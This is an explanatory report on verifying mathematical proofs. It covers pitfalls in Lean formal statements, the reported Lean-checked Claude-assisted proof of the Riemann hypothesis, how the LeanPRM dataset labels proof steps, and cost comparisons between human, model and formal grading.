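Only theorem B rules out that √2 is a fraction of two whole numbers, though theorem A seems to do so too. B divides a and b as real numbers. In A, the inner ℕ makes Lean divide them as whole numbers and drop the remainder, so 7/5 is 1. A therefore states only that √2 is not a whole number, which is obvious because √2 lies between 1 and 2. Someone could prove A in a few lines, and every kernel would rightly accept the proof.

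Such traps are common because a function in Lean has to return a value for every input. Dividing by zero gives 0, and so does subtracting 5 from 2 in the whole numbers. In the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive*, someone who had claimed a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis admitted misunderstanding how Lean handles such restrictions. They then posted a rebuilt version that supposedly compiled without "sorry" or extra axioms, but the hypothesis remained open.

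### Seventeen million lines for the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann zeta function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the Riemann hypothesis is that all its other zeros have real part 1/2. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes a project that added the theory of this function to Mathlib, along with a formal statement of the hypothesis. The statement has to exclude the zeros at negative even numbers, since it would otherwise be false. It also excludes the number 1, where the function is undefined but must still have a value in Lean.

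On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann Hypothesis together with the company's model Claude. He published a four-page note and a Lean library, but no human-readable proof. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that he considered a full written version unreadable. The note, quoted at length in thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, describes an argument in the tradition of Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting. Alpöge says he chose the direction, but "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". In a footnote, he warns that his account of Claude's part might make no sense and refers doubters to the Lean code.

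A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof in a joint statement, which IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想* (2026) reprints in full. They applied four criteria from a 12 November post on the Xena Project, a blog about Lean. The statement of the theorem has to be correct, the code has to compile, the code has to prove that statement, and the proof has to be valid.

Andrew Sutherland of MIT kept a public log of the checks. According to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026), he compiled all 175,187 files, with 17,374,215 lines of code, without an error. The joint statement and the log cover most of the ways in which a Lean proof can mislead:

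| What could go wrong | How people checked it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The theorem isn't the Riemann hypothesis | two tools compared it with Mathlib's definition | exact match |
| The proof assumes something extra | Sutherland listed its axioms | only the three standard ones |
| One checker has a bug | others ran different checkers | all finished checks accepted the proof |
| The source files contain malicious code | the checkers read an exported copy of the raw proof, which can't run code | no effect on the checks |
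| People checked different versions | dozens rebuilt the library | same exported proof |

The checks were quick for a proof of this size. Nanoda, a checker written in Rust, accepted the exported proof in about 27 minutes and 42 seconds, and another, con-leche, took about 3 minutes and 15 seconds. A third, lean4lean, stopped on five files that exceeded its limit on computing steps, then accepted them when Sutherland raised the limit. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* reports that one rebuild, on an isolated machine without a network connection, reproduced more than 61.5 billion bytes exactly.

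Con-leche and a related checker, con-ron, come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false proof, provided that set theory is sound. Lean's official kernel has no such guarantee. A flaw in Lean's logic could have made every program that implements it faithfully accept false proofs, so these two checkers add more assurance than another copy of the kernel would.

The accounts differ on whether Lean's official kernel had accepted the whole exported proof. The communities' joint statement lists it among the checkers that accepted the export, but *Гипотеза Римана* (2026), an article on the technology site ixbt.com, reports that on 22 November Sutherland's log still showed the kernel's check of the whole export as unfinished. ENTER.CO notes that the kernel had already accepted every file separately, which may be what the communities meant. The discrepancy hardly affects the verdict, since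 other programs had accepted the complete proof.

Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* claims that the proof could be wrong only if all the checkers had unnoticed bugs at once. The one other possibility is that Mathlib's definition fails to capture the hypothesis, which is very unlikely. Experts in Lean and number theory have examined the definition, and it was public long before the proof, so Alpöge couldn't have shaped it to suit his argument. Sutherland also tested whether the proof leads to other statements known to be equivalent to the hypothesis, and those derivations would probably fail if the definition were subtly wrong.

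The certificate from the two communities covers only the classical Riemann hypothesis. Sutherland checked five main theorems, including a generalized version for Dirichlet L-functions, a family of functions related to the zeta function. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) notes that this doesn't extend to all wider classes of L-functions. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors.

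### A theorem that nobody can explain yet

In his note, quoted in Mint (2026), Alpöge admits that he is presenting the argument "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics". Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto called the formal proof "exceedingly likely to be correct" but added that no human understands it yet. It is therefore unclear whether the proof meets De Toffoli's condition that people with the right training could grasp it.

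Some of the 17 million lines may not be needed. HeadTopics' *AIが数学界屈指の難問「リーマン予想」を証明。人間はその解読に苦闘している*, which passes on a report by WIRED Japan, says Alpöge acknowledged that the Lean files contain a lot of obvious junk but noted that they compile. He also said he was joking when he gave the length of the written draft as 250,000 pages. Abhishek Saha of Queen Mary University of London thinks mathematicians working together could get a readable version under 10,000 pages, and possibly under 1,000. Rubinstein has published a draft that explains the methods. Alessandro Maria Masullo has a rival proof of more than 900 pages, written without AI, but he hasn't finished it and other mathematicians are still working through it.

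How much people learn from a formal proof depends on what they already knew. In August 2026, Anthropic (2026) had Claude formalize Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles proved in the 1990s. The formalization has 29,511 theorems in about 13 million lines of Lean, uses the same three axioms, and passed two outside checkers. Kevin Buzzard, who leads a community project to formalize the same theorem, compiled the code himself. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, he thinks we learn nothing about mathematics from the result. Mathematicians did learn something new from the Riemann proof, since the hypothesis was open, but so far they have learned little beyond the fact that it is true.

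The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for each of seven famous problems, has not recognized the proof as a solution. HeadTopics' *クレイ数学研究所、リーマン予想の解決を認め進行中問題へ移行* reports that the institute still listed the hypothesis as "Unsolved" on 22 November and later moved it to "Active problems". The rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians, so Clay can't award the prize before late 2028. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Clay's president, Martin Bridson, told BBC News in December that "the rules of the prize were drawn up in a pre-AI era" and that the institute had not decided whether Alpöge should receive the prize.

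### The Navier–Stokes claims

OpenAI had claimed on 8 September to have solved another of the seven problems, which is whether smooth solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations for the motion of fluids always stay smooth. Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026) reports that about 10,000 of OpenAI's agents worked on it for 88 hours, and that the company won't seek the prize. Hindustan Times reports that Alpöge released work with Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York University, also on 8 September. They had proved that solutions of some fluid equations can stop being smooth after a finite time if a smooth external force acts on the fluid.

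OpenAI's claim also concerns a version in which an outside force acts on the fluid. Clay's official description allows a solver to show that a solution breaks down under a smooth force, but the force must also fade quickly at large distances and over time. A formal statement that left out the fading requirement could be much easier to prove, and the kernel would still accept the proof. For any Lean proof of the result, someone who knows the problem would have to compare every condition with the official text. The Lean and Mathlib communities had an easier task with the Riemann hypothesis, because they could use an existing definition.

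UA.News' *Інститут Клея не вирішив, чи дати $1 млн за розв’язання гіпотези Рімана*, summarizing the BBC's report, says people have not yet checked OpenAI's solution to the same level of confidence as the Riemann proof. Clay seems fairly convinced. In November, it described the problem as apparently settled but listed it as "Active", according to 科学なるほど新聞's *ミレニアム懸賞問題（1問100万ドルがかかった、数学の7つの難問）とは？* (2026).

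Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger result on 20 November, the same day as the Riemann announcement. The Hindustan Times article *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reported at the time that nobody outside the team had checked it.

### Judging a written proof by formalizing it

The Riemann proof exists only as Lean code, so only the code can be judged. Usually, though, a model has written a proof in English and someone wants to know whether that proof is correct. Translating it into Lean and using the result as the label can mark a correct proof as incorrect or an incorrect proof as correct.

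Suppose a student proves that √2 is irrational and justifies the key step by writing, "a² is even, so a is even, because any number that divides a² also divides a." The reason is false, since 4 divides 2² but not 2. But a is still even whenever a² is, and Mathlib already contains a proof of this. A translator can state the step in Lean and call a tactic to prove it. Lean will accept the step, and the student's false reason will never appear in the file. Anyone who grades the student's proof by whether Lean accepts the translation would give it full marks.

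Human translators do this kind of repair on purpose. In large projects, mathematicians first write a blueprint, filling gaps and fixing slips as they go. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes the blueprint as a map of the proof that shows every formalized statement and how the statements depend on one another. In the best-known case, Peter Scholze asked the Lean community to check a theorem because he still had doubts about his proof, and a team led by Johan Commelin did so. According to Lean (2026), the team made minor corrections and simplified the proof without fully understanding it. This was an excellent outcome for Scholze, but a strict grader would have to mark his original text for whatever the team had to correct.

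Translating a written proof into a formal one often adds a lot of material. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog about theoretical computer science, defines the de Bruijn factor as the ratio of the formal proof's length to the written proof's length. If the factor is ten, the translator supplied most of the formal proof, and some of what they added may be an argument the author didn't have.

A failed translation is even weaker evidence of whether the written proof is correct. For example, the harmonic number 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n is not a whole number for n ≥ 2. If the translator leaves the fractions as divisions of whole numbers, Lean rounds every term after the first down to 0, and the sum is exactly 1. Lean then can't prove that the sum isn't a whole number, even if the written proof is correct. More often, a translation fails because the translator used a theorem in the wrong form or a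 tactic ran out of time.

The possible results therefore support quite different conclusions about a written proof:

| Result | The theorem | The written proof |
|---|---|---|
| Lean accepts some proof of the theorem | true, if the statement is faithful | could still be wrong |
| Lean accepts a translation of every step | true, if the statement is faithful | each claim holds, but the reasons given may be wrong |
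| Lean rejects a step | could be true or false | could be right or wrong |
| Lean accepts a proof that one of the claims is false | could be true or false | contains an error, if the translation of the claim is faithful |

Only the result in the last row settles anything about the text, and it is rare because someone has to guess which claim is false and then disprove it. The first row is enough for a grader who cares only whether the theorem is true, which covers most uses of the Lean proofs among OpenAI's 722 manuscripts. The first row isn't enough for training a model to judge or write English proofs, because the labels have to describe the English.

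### How LeanPRM turns Lean's verdicts into labels

In LeanPRM, the dataset that Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues released in October 2026, the model writes each English step together with its Lean command, so a failure in the code points to one sentence. This also avoids translating finished proofs. The dataset has proofs for about 17,800 theorem statements from public collections. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote most of these proofs, and Claude Opus 4.8 wrote some earlier ones.

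The model writes the whole proof in one pass without seeing Lean's output. Otherwise it would correct its mistakes or give up, and the team would lose the errors it wants to label. In one example, the fifth step of a six-step group theory proof claims without justification that a certain operation leaves the element x unchanged. Lean rejects the matching command, so the first four steps count as correct and the last two as incorrect.

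Lean also rejects some sound steps, so a second model uses the proof and Lean's error message to classify each failure as one of six kinds of mathematical error, such as a missing case or a wrong construction, or one of four kinds of coding failure. If it finds a mathematical error, it also names the first failing step. If it finds only a coding failure, it may repair the command once without changing the mathematics, and the repaired proof stays in the dataset only if Lean accepts it. When Lean accepts a proof, the second model compares the English with the code and can discard the proof if they don't match.

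The team got labels for 13,940 of the 17,800 statements. The other 22% include proofs in which the English and the code disagreed, but also badly posed statements and unreadable output. So the second model detected unfaithful translations in at most about 22% of cases, and possibly in far fewer. This figure doesn't count mismatches that the model missed.

To test the labels, the team had Claude Opus 5 read samples of the data without seeing them. In a first check of 99 proofs, it found an error in just one of the 52 that the dataset labeled correct. Of the 47 labeled incorrect, it found an error in only 27. In a second check, it read 30 rejected steps from each of six classes:

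| Reason for the rejection, according to the second model | Type | Steps judged sound |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting in the wrong direction | coding | 28 of 30 |
| Theorem applied in the wrong form | coding | 26 of 30 |
| Other | coding | 26 of 30 |
| Tactic used for something it can't do | coding | 23 of 30 |
| Unjustified assumption | mathematical | 13 of 30 |
| Invalid bound in an inequality | mathematical | 13 of 30 |

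Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues responded by removing every proof whose first failure was a coding failure, a little over a third of the incorrect proofs. This left 6,370 correct and 4,264 incorrect proofs.

The removal was clearly right, but the two mathematical classes are still a problem. Together they make up about half of the remaining incorrect proofs. If 13 of 30 rejected steps in each are sound, roughly 900 of the 4,264 proofs have their first error marked in the wrong place or contain no error. With a sample of 60 steps, the plausible range is about 700 to 1,200, and the unaudited classes could add more. The estimate could also be too high, because Claude Opus 5 may have accepted some wrong steps. It belongs to the same family as the models that wrote the proofs, and model graders tend to be least accurate on proofs from their own family.

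Lean's acceptances are so much more reliable than its rejections because a wrong step gets a good label only if the code proves something other than what the English claims and the second model doesn't notice, while a sound step gets a bad label whenever the second model mistakes a flaw in the code for a mathematical one. A dataset that used only Lean's acceptances would have much more accurate labels, but a verifier can't learn to find errors without examples of them.

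The test set of 200 proofs comes from the same process, so it probably contains similar mistakes. Four commercial models, three from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, all disagreed with the labels on the same 26 proofs. The models may be making the same errors, but those 26 proofs are also the first ones to check for wrong labels.

Training on LeanPRM helped verifiers less with choosing proofs than with judging them. Given 16 proofs for each olympiad problem, the verifier trained on LeanPRM chose a correct one 35.9% of the time, compared with 33.2% for the verifier trained on PRM800K and 32.4% for random choice. The gains may also come from the kind of text rather than from Lean's labels, since LeanPRM consists of proofs and PRM800K of solutions to problems with a final answer. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues write that they didn't train a verifier on the same proofs with labels from a model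 grader, which would separate the two explanations.

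## What each kind of checking costs

Most of the price of a verdict is somebody's time. The cost per proof is roughly

cost = g × t × w + d × s × w + F / N

where g is the number of gradings per proof, t is the hours for one grading and w is the hourly rate. Graders disagree on a share d of the proofs, and settling each disagreement takes s hours. F is the fixed cost of training judges and writing guidelines, which the N proofs share. For a model grader, the price of one run replaces t × w.

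### Hours per proof

For Hard2Verify, Pandit and colleagues report that a solution took 90 minutes to grade and 63 minutes to review on average, and that the longest took up to four hours. At those averages, the 200 solutions took 510 hours, or about 16 minutes for each of the 1,860 steps. The team gives a total of "over 500 hours", so the 63 minutes must cover all three rounds of review combined.

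The work was slow because the instructions required detailed checks. If a step cited a theorem, annotators had to check that all the theorem's assumptions held and that the solution stated the theorem's conclusion correctly. If a solution described a second case as similar to the first, they had to verify that the argument carried over.

The judges for the Open Proof Corpus must have been much faster. Each gave about 430 verdicts in four weeks, so even with 40-hour weeks they could have spent an average of only about 22 minutes on each proof. Their task was easier because they gave one verdict for the whole proof and could stop at the first fatal error. Ma and colleagues note that weak proofs are also much easier to grade. They collected grades for proofs by two small models, and 70% of one model's proofs and 72% of the other's earned no points.

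Research proofs take far longer to check. In the second round of First Proof, 30 referees met for two days to check 39 solutions. That is about a day and a half of expert time per solution, not counting any reading outside the meeting. An extreme case is Thomas Hales's 1998 proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. Twelve referees worked on it for about four years, then reported that they were 99% certain it was correct.

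### Hourly rates

Teams that label mathematics rarely publish what they pay. Ma and colleagues write that they "fairly compensated" their experts, without giving a figure. The closest published rates are for related work, and they vary a lot:

| Source | Workers | Task | Rate per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SafeTutors* (2026) | undergraduates in mathematics, physics and chemistry | checking tutoring dialogues | $5 |
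| *SafeTutors* | crowd workers | annotating tutoring dialogues | $10 |
| *SafeTutors* | doctoral students with teaching experience | annotating risks in tutoring dialogues | $15 |
| *Cost-of-Pass* (2025) | graduate-level experts | writing and validating hard science questions | about $100 |

The *SafeTutors* rates are the team's own figures, and the undergraduate rate probably reflects local wages, since the team describes it as above the local minimum. The $100 hourly rate comes from a team that built a test of graduate-level science questions. *Cost-of-Pass* uses this rate to estimate that having an expert answer one of the questions, at 35 minutes each, would cost $58.

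The 510 hours for Hard2Verify would cost $7,650 at $15 an hour and $51,000 at $100 an hour, or between $38 and $255 per solution, plus the fee of the company that supplied the annotators.

Assuming experts are paid $100 an hour and work eight hours a day, a First Proof verdict costs about $1,230. *ProofCouncil* reports model costs of about $350 per problem for its own system and about $12 for its baseline, a single query to GPT-5.5 Pro. On these assumptions, having experts check a proof cost more than three times as much as generating one with ProofCouncil and about a hundred times as much as generating one with the single query. ProofCouncil solved six of the nine problems in that comparison and GPT-5.5 Pro solved four, so their model costs per solved problem were about $525 and $27.

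### Second opinions and disputes

Reliable labels need more than one reading. For ProofBench, double grading raised the number of gradings from 435 to about 613, not counting the calibration round. Ma and colleagues also had a doctoral student and a professor supervise the sessions in dedicated meeting rooms.

Discarding disputed solutions makes labels even more expensive. Each solution that PROCESSBENCH dropped had already been read five times. Including those, PROCESSBENCH needed about 19,000 readings to get 3,400 labels, or between five and six per label.

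The number of disputes depends on what counts as a dispute. With yes-or-no verdicts, as in the Open Proof Corpus, about 10% of the proofs need a discussion. Under the ProofBench rule, which requires discussion only when grades differ by more than a point, about 12.5% do. Ospanov and colleagues had their two annotators agree on a single grade whenever their grades differed, which happened on about 20 of the 48 solutions (42%). A team that wants exact scores must therefore hold about four times as many discussions as one that only needs a pass or a fail.

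### What a model's verdict costs

Dekoninck and colleagues list a cost of $117.77 for running GPT-5 on their 292 test proofs. They report accuracy for one pass and for a majority vote over five, and the cost could refer to either. Checking one proof once would cost about 40 cents if the total covers one pass, or about 8 cents if it covers five.

The cost of GPT-4.1 in the same test, $20.33 or about 7 cents per proof, suggests that the figures cover five passes. OpenAI charged $2 per million input tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) for GPT-4.1 and $8 per million output tokens. If the instructions, problem and proof came to 3,500 tokens, reading them once cost 0.7 cents. A single pass costing 7 cents would then include about 7,800 output tokens, which is implausibly long for a model that doesn't reason at length before answering. With five passes, GPT-4.1 would have written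 about 870 tokens in each, or a few paragraphs. So GPT-5 probably cost about 8 cents per vote and 40 cents per majority verdict.

Grayzel gives the prices of single verdicts on a sample of 200 proofs from IMO-GradingBench, as charged in May 2026. The next table puts both sets of prices side by side, assuming five votes for the first:

| Grader | Test | Price per verdict | Matches the human verdict |
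|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, five votes | Open Proof Corpus | 40¢ | 90.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, five votes | Open Proof Corpus | 46¢ | 88.1% |
| o4-mini, five votes | Open Proof Corpus | 10¢ | 85.3% |
| Qwen3-235B, five votes | Open Proof Corpus | 1.3¢ | 84.6% |
| o3, five votes | Open Proof Corpus | 32¢ | 84.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | IMO-GradingBench | 16¢ | 85.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high reasoning | IMO-GradingBench | 14¢ | 84.0% |
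| Gemini 3.1 Pro, default | IMO-GradingBench | 3.5¢ | 84.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | IMO-GradingBench | 0.16¢ | 87.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | IMO-GradingBench | 0.35¢ | 86.0% |

Percentages from the two tests aren't comparable because the proofs and pass marks differ. Within each test, price doesn't predict accuracy well. Qwen3-235B did as well as o3 for about a twenty-fifth of the price, and GPT-OSS-120B cost about a hundredth as much as Claude Opus 4.7. Grayzel's 200 proofs are too few to rank the leading graders, but their prices differ far more than their accuracy plausibly could.

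More reasoning improves agreement with human verdicts for some models but not others. Gemini 3.1 Pro used about four times as many reasoning tokens on its high setting, but its agreement rate did not change. On a different sample, GPT-OSS-120B's agreement rose from 72% at minimal effort to 84% at its highest.

The price also depends on the proofs. Dekoninck and colleagues paid about 16 cents per proof to have GPT-5 check 560 solutions to Putnam problems, compared with 40 cents for other proofs. The majority vote among GPT-5's verdicts matched the human verdict 84.0% of the time, while o4-mini reached 85.1% for about half the price.

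These prices leave out two costs. One is writing the reference solution. Grayzel's graders always had one for free because contests publish their solutions, but someone has to write one for a new problem. Grayzel cites a 2026 experiment by Naik and colleagues in which graders worked without references, and the cheap models trailed the expensive ones by about 10% in accuracy.

Another cost is the human grading needed to find out whether a grader can be trusted on a new kind of proof. If an expert spends half an hour on each of 200 proofs at $50 an hour, the grading costs $5,000. Running Grayzel's three cheap graders on the same 200 proofs cost $1.73.

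Expensive models may be worth their price for assigning partial credit. On the 200 proofs, the scores of Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had somewhat higher rank correlations with the human scores (0.70 to 0.72) than those of the cheap models (0.62 to 0.68). Grayzel warns that this gap could be due to the small sample.

### Writing a formal proof

Formal checking has three costs, which are writing the proof in a language such as Lean, running the checker, and reading the statement. Writing has always been by far the largest. Four well-known projects show how it has changed:

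| Theorem | Who formalized it | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Odd order theorem, about finite groups (finished 2012) | a team led by Georges Gonthier | six years |
| Kepler conjecture (finished 2014) | Thomas Hales and about 20 others, in the Flyspeck project | eleven years |
| Peter Scholze's theorem (finished 2022) | a team led by Johan Commelin | about a year and a half |
| Strong prime number theorem (finished 2025) | Gauss, an AI system from the company Math, Inc. | three weeks, according to the company |

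Hales started Flyspeck because the referees of his proof were not fully certain it was correct. Early on, he estimated that it would take about 20 person-years. At $50 an hour and 2,000 hours a year, that is $2 million of labor for one theorem. Gauss needed far less time, but it followed a plan supplied by human experts.

In the 2000s, the computer scientist Freek Wiedijk estimated that formalizing one page of an undergraduate mathematics textbook takes about a week. In 2025, common estimates still ranged from days to weeks per page. In 2026, Claude formalized Fermat's Last Theorem in about 13 million lines. Kevin Buzzard's project to formalize the same theorem had begun in 2024 with five years of funding.

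It's hard to say what machine formalization costs in dollars because companies publish line counts more often than bills. The cost of a success also includes failed attempts, so if a system succeeds one time in five, each success costs five times as much as an attempt. Dekoninck and colleagues report that the best openly available formal prover in 2025 solved less than 19% of a set of Putnam problems, while Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote correct English proofs for almost 83%. Seed-Prover, a private system that makes many attempts and revises them, reached 50%. The formal provers had to find the proofs as well, which is harder than translating finished ones, but a translator also fails on some correct proofs.

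### The de Bruijn factor

The de Bruijn factor is the ratio of a formal proof's length to the length of the informal proof. It is named after N. G. de Bruijn, who built one of the first proof-checking systems in the late 1960s. Wiedijk measured it on several formalizations and got about 4, after compressing both files so that long names and indentation wouldn't count.

The factor can be much smaller for an easy proof. "The square of an odd number is odd, because (2k + 1)² = 2(2k² + 2k) + 1." has 72 characters. A Lean version has 104, counting spaces:

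```
theorem odd_sq (n : ℕ) (h : Odd n) : Odd (n^2) := by
  obtain ⟨k, rfl⟩ := h
  exact ⟨2*k^2 + 2*k, by ring⟩
```

Without compression, the factor is about 1.4. It is this low because Mathlib already defines odd numbers and the "ring" tactic does the algebra. Otherwise, the author would have to supply the definition and justify each rearrangement.

For Fermat's Last Theorem, the factor is about 2,500. Andrew Wiles's paper and its companion with Richard Taylor have about 130 pages, or 5,200 lines at 40 lines per page, compared with the 13 million lines in Lean. This comparison is unfair because the two papers cite decades of earlier theorems without proving them, while Lean needs proofs of all of them. A fair factor would count the cited literature as part of the written proof.

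The factor is also a poor measure of labor, because typing takes little of the time. Most of the time goes into finding the arguments that the written proof leaves out and stating each claim in a form the library can use, so the factor could stay the same while models made formalization much faster.

### Running the checker and reading the statement

Running the checker costs little. One independent checker took less than half an hour to check the 17 million lines of the Riemann hypothesis proof. Flyspeck needed unusually heavy computation because Hales's proof depends on many computer calculations. Checking its nonlinear inequalities took about 5,000 processor-hours, which would cost around $250 at 5 cents per processor-hour.

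An expert in Lean has to check the formal statement of each theorem, but only once. If a contest problem has 30 candidate proofs, the same checked statement works for all of them. The check takes the least work when Mathlib already contains the statement, as it did for the Riemann hypothesis.

Grading a particular written proof adds another cost, because someone also has to check that the formal steps match the English ones.

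### A budget for 1,000 olympiad proofs

To compare the methods, suppose that a team wants pass-or-fail verdicts on the 1,000 proofs in IMO-GradingBench. They answer 30 problems, and human graders gave 341 of them at least 6 points, which is a pass. The budget rests on these assumptions:

- An expert earns $50 an hour, grades a proof in half an hour, and settles a dispute in an hour.
- Each expert is wrong on 5% of proofs, independently of other experts. Two experts then disagree on 9.5%.
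- Training takes 100 hours in total, about what two experts would need to calibrate on 108 proofs each.
- Formalizing a proof by hand takes a 40-hour week, since an olympiad solution is about a page long.
- A machine translation costs $12 per proof, and Lean accepts it for 80% of the sound proofs and none of the flawed ones.

The last assumption is mostly a guess. The $12 is what one GPT-5.5 Pro query cost in *ProofCouncil*'s comparison. The 80% is probably generous, because Lean would also reject small slips that a human grader forgives.

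**Two experts grade every proof**, which takes 1,000 hours. A third settles about 95 disputes in 95 hours. Training brings the total to 1,195 hours, or $59,750. The first two experts are both wrong on the same 0.25% of the proofs, and the third is wrong on 5% of the disputes, so about seven final verdicts are wrong.

**Model graders, with experts on disputes.** Grayzel's three cheap models grade every proof. Two experts read only the proofs on which the models disagree, and a third settles the experts' disputes as before. Grayzel doesn't state how many proofs the models disagree on, but his results imply 233 of 1,000. The three models passed 340, 423 and 508 proofs, for a total of 1,271 passes. All three passed 310 proofs and at least two passed 418, so exactly two passed 108. That leaves 1,271 − 3 × 310 − 2 × 108 = 125 proofs that only one model passed, and 108 + 125 = 233.

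The experts need 255 hours for the 233 proofs and 100 for training, which costs $17,750. The models cost about $9.

The models' common verdict differed from the human label on 57 of the 767 proofs. They passed 45 proofs that the human had failed and failed 12 that the human had passed. If the human labels are all correct, the models were wrong on all 57. If 5% of the labels are wrong and the errors are independent, the models were wrong on about 21 proofs. Experts would make about two more mistakes on the proofs on which the models split, or somewhat more if those proofs are harder than average.

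**Full formalization.** Formalizing 1,000 proofs by hand takes 40,000 hours and costs $2 million. Even at one day per proof, it would cost $400,000. Formalization would catch almost every false step, but people would still have to decide which gaps should lose points, because Lean only shows that a gap can be filled.

Machine translation is cheaper but doesn't save much expert time. Lean accepts about 273 proofs, and an expert spends half an hour comparing the English with the code for each one. The other 727 go to two experts, because Lean may have rejected a proof only because it was translated badly. Including 30 hours for reading the problem statements, the experts work about 1,060 hours.

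| Plan | Expert hours | Cost | Expected wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts twice | 1,195 | $59,750 | 7 |
| Model graders, experts on disputes | 355 | $17,760 | 23 to 59 |
| Machine formalization, experts on rejected proofs | 1,060 | $65,000 | 5, plus unnoticed mistranslations |
| Formalization by hand | 40,000 | $2 million | near 0, apart from disputes over gaps |

Model graders are the cheapest option at any realistic hourly rate because they cut expert time by about 70%, and even GPT-5 with five votes would add only about $400. Having two experts read everything costs $42,000 more and avoids 16 to 52 wrong verdicts, or $800 to $2,600 per error avoided. That could be worth it for a benchmark's answer key, but it's harder to justify for training data.

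Which of the two middle-priced plans is cheaper depends on the cost of machine translation. Even if Lean accepted every sound proof, machine formalization would be cheaper than two experts only if translation cost less than about $8.60 per proof. Most of the proofs in this set are flawed, and using Lean doesn't reduce how much the experts have to read for those.

The ranking by wrong verdicts depends mainly on the assumption that experts err independently. If about a fifth of the proofs contain a subtle flaw that each expert misses half the time, two experts would disagree just as often as they would if they erred independently, but the first plan would leave about 50 wrong verdicts instead of seven. With 5% of the human labels wrong, the models would give about 95 wrong verdicts on the 767 proofs if they repeated every human mistake, and about 19 if they repeated none. If models catch many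 of the flaws that people overlook, the $17,760 plan could be more accurate than the $59,750 plan.
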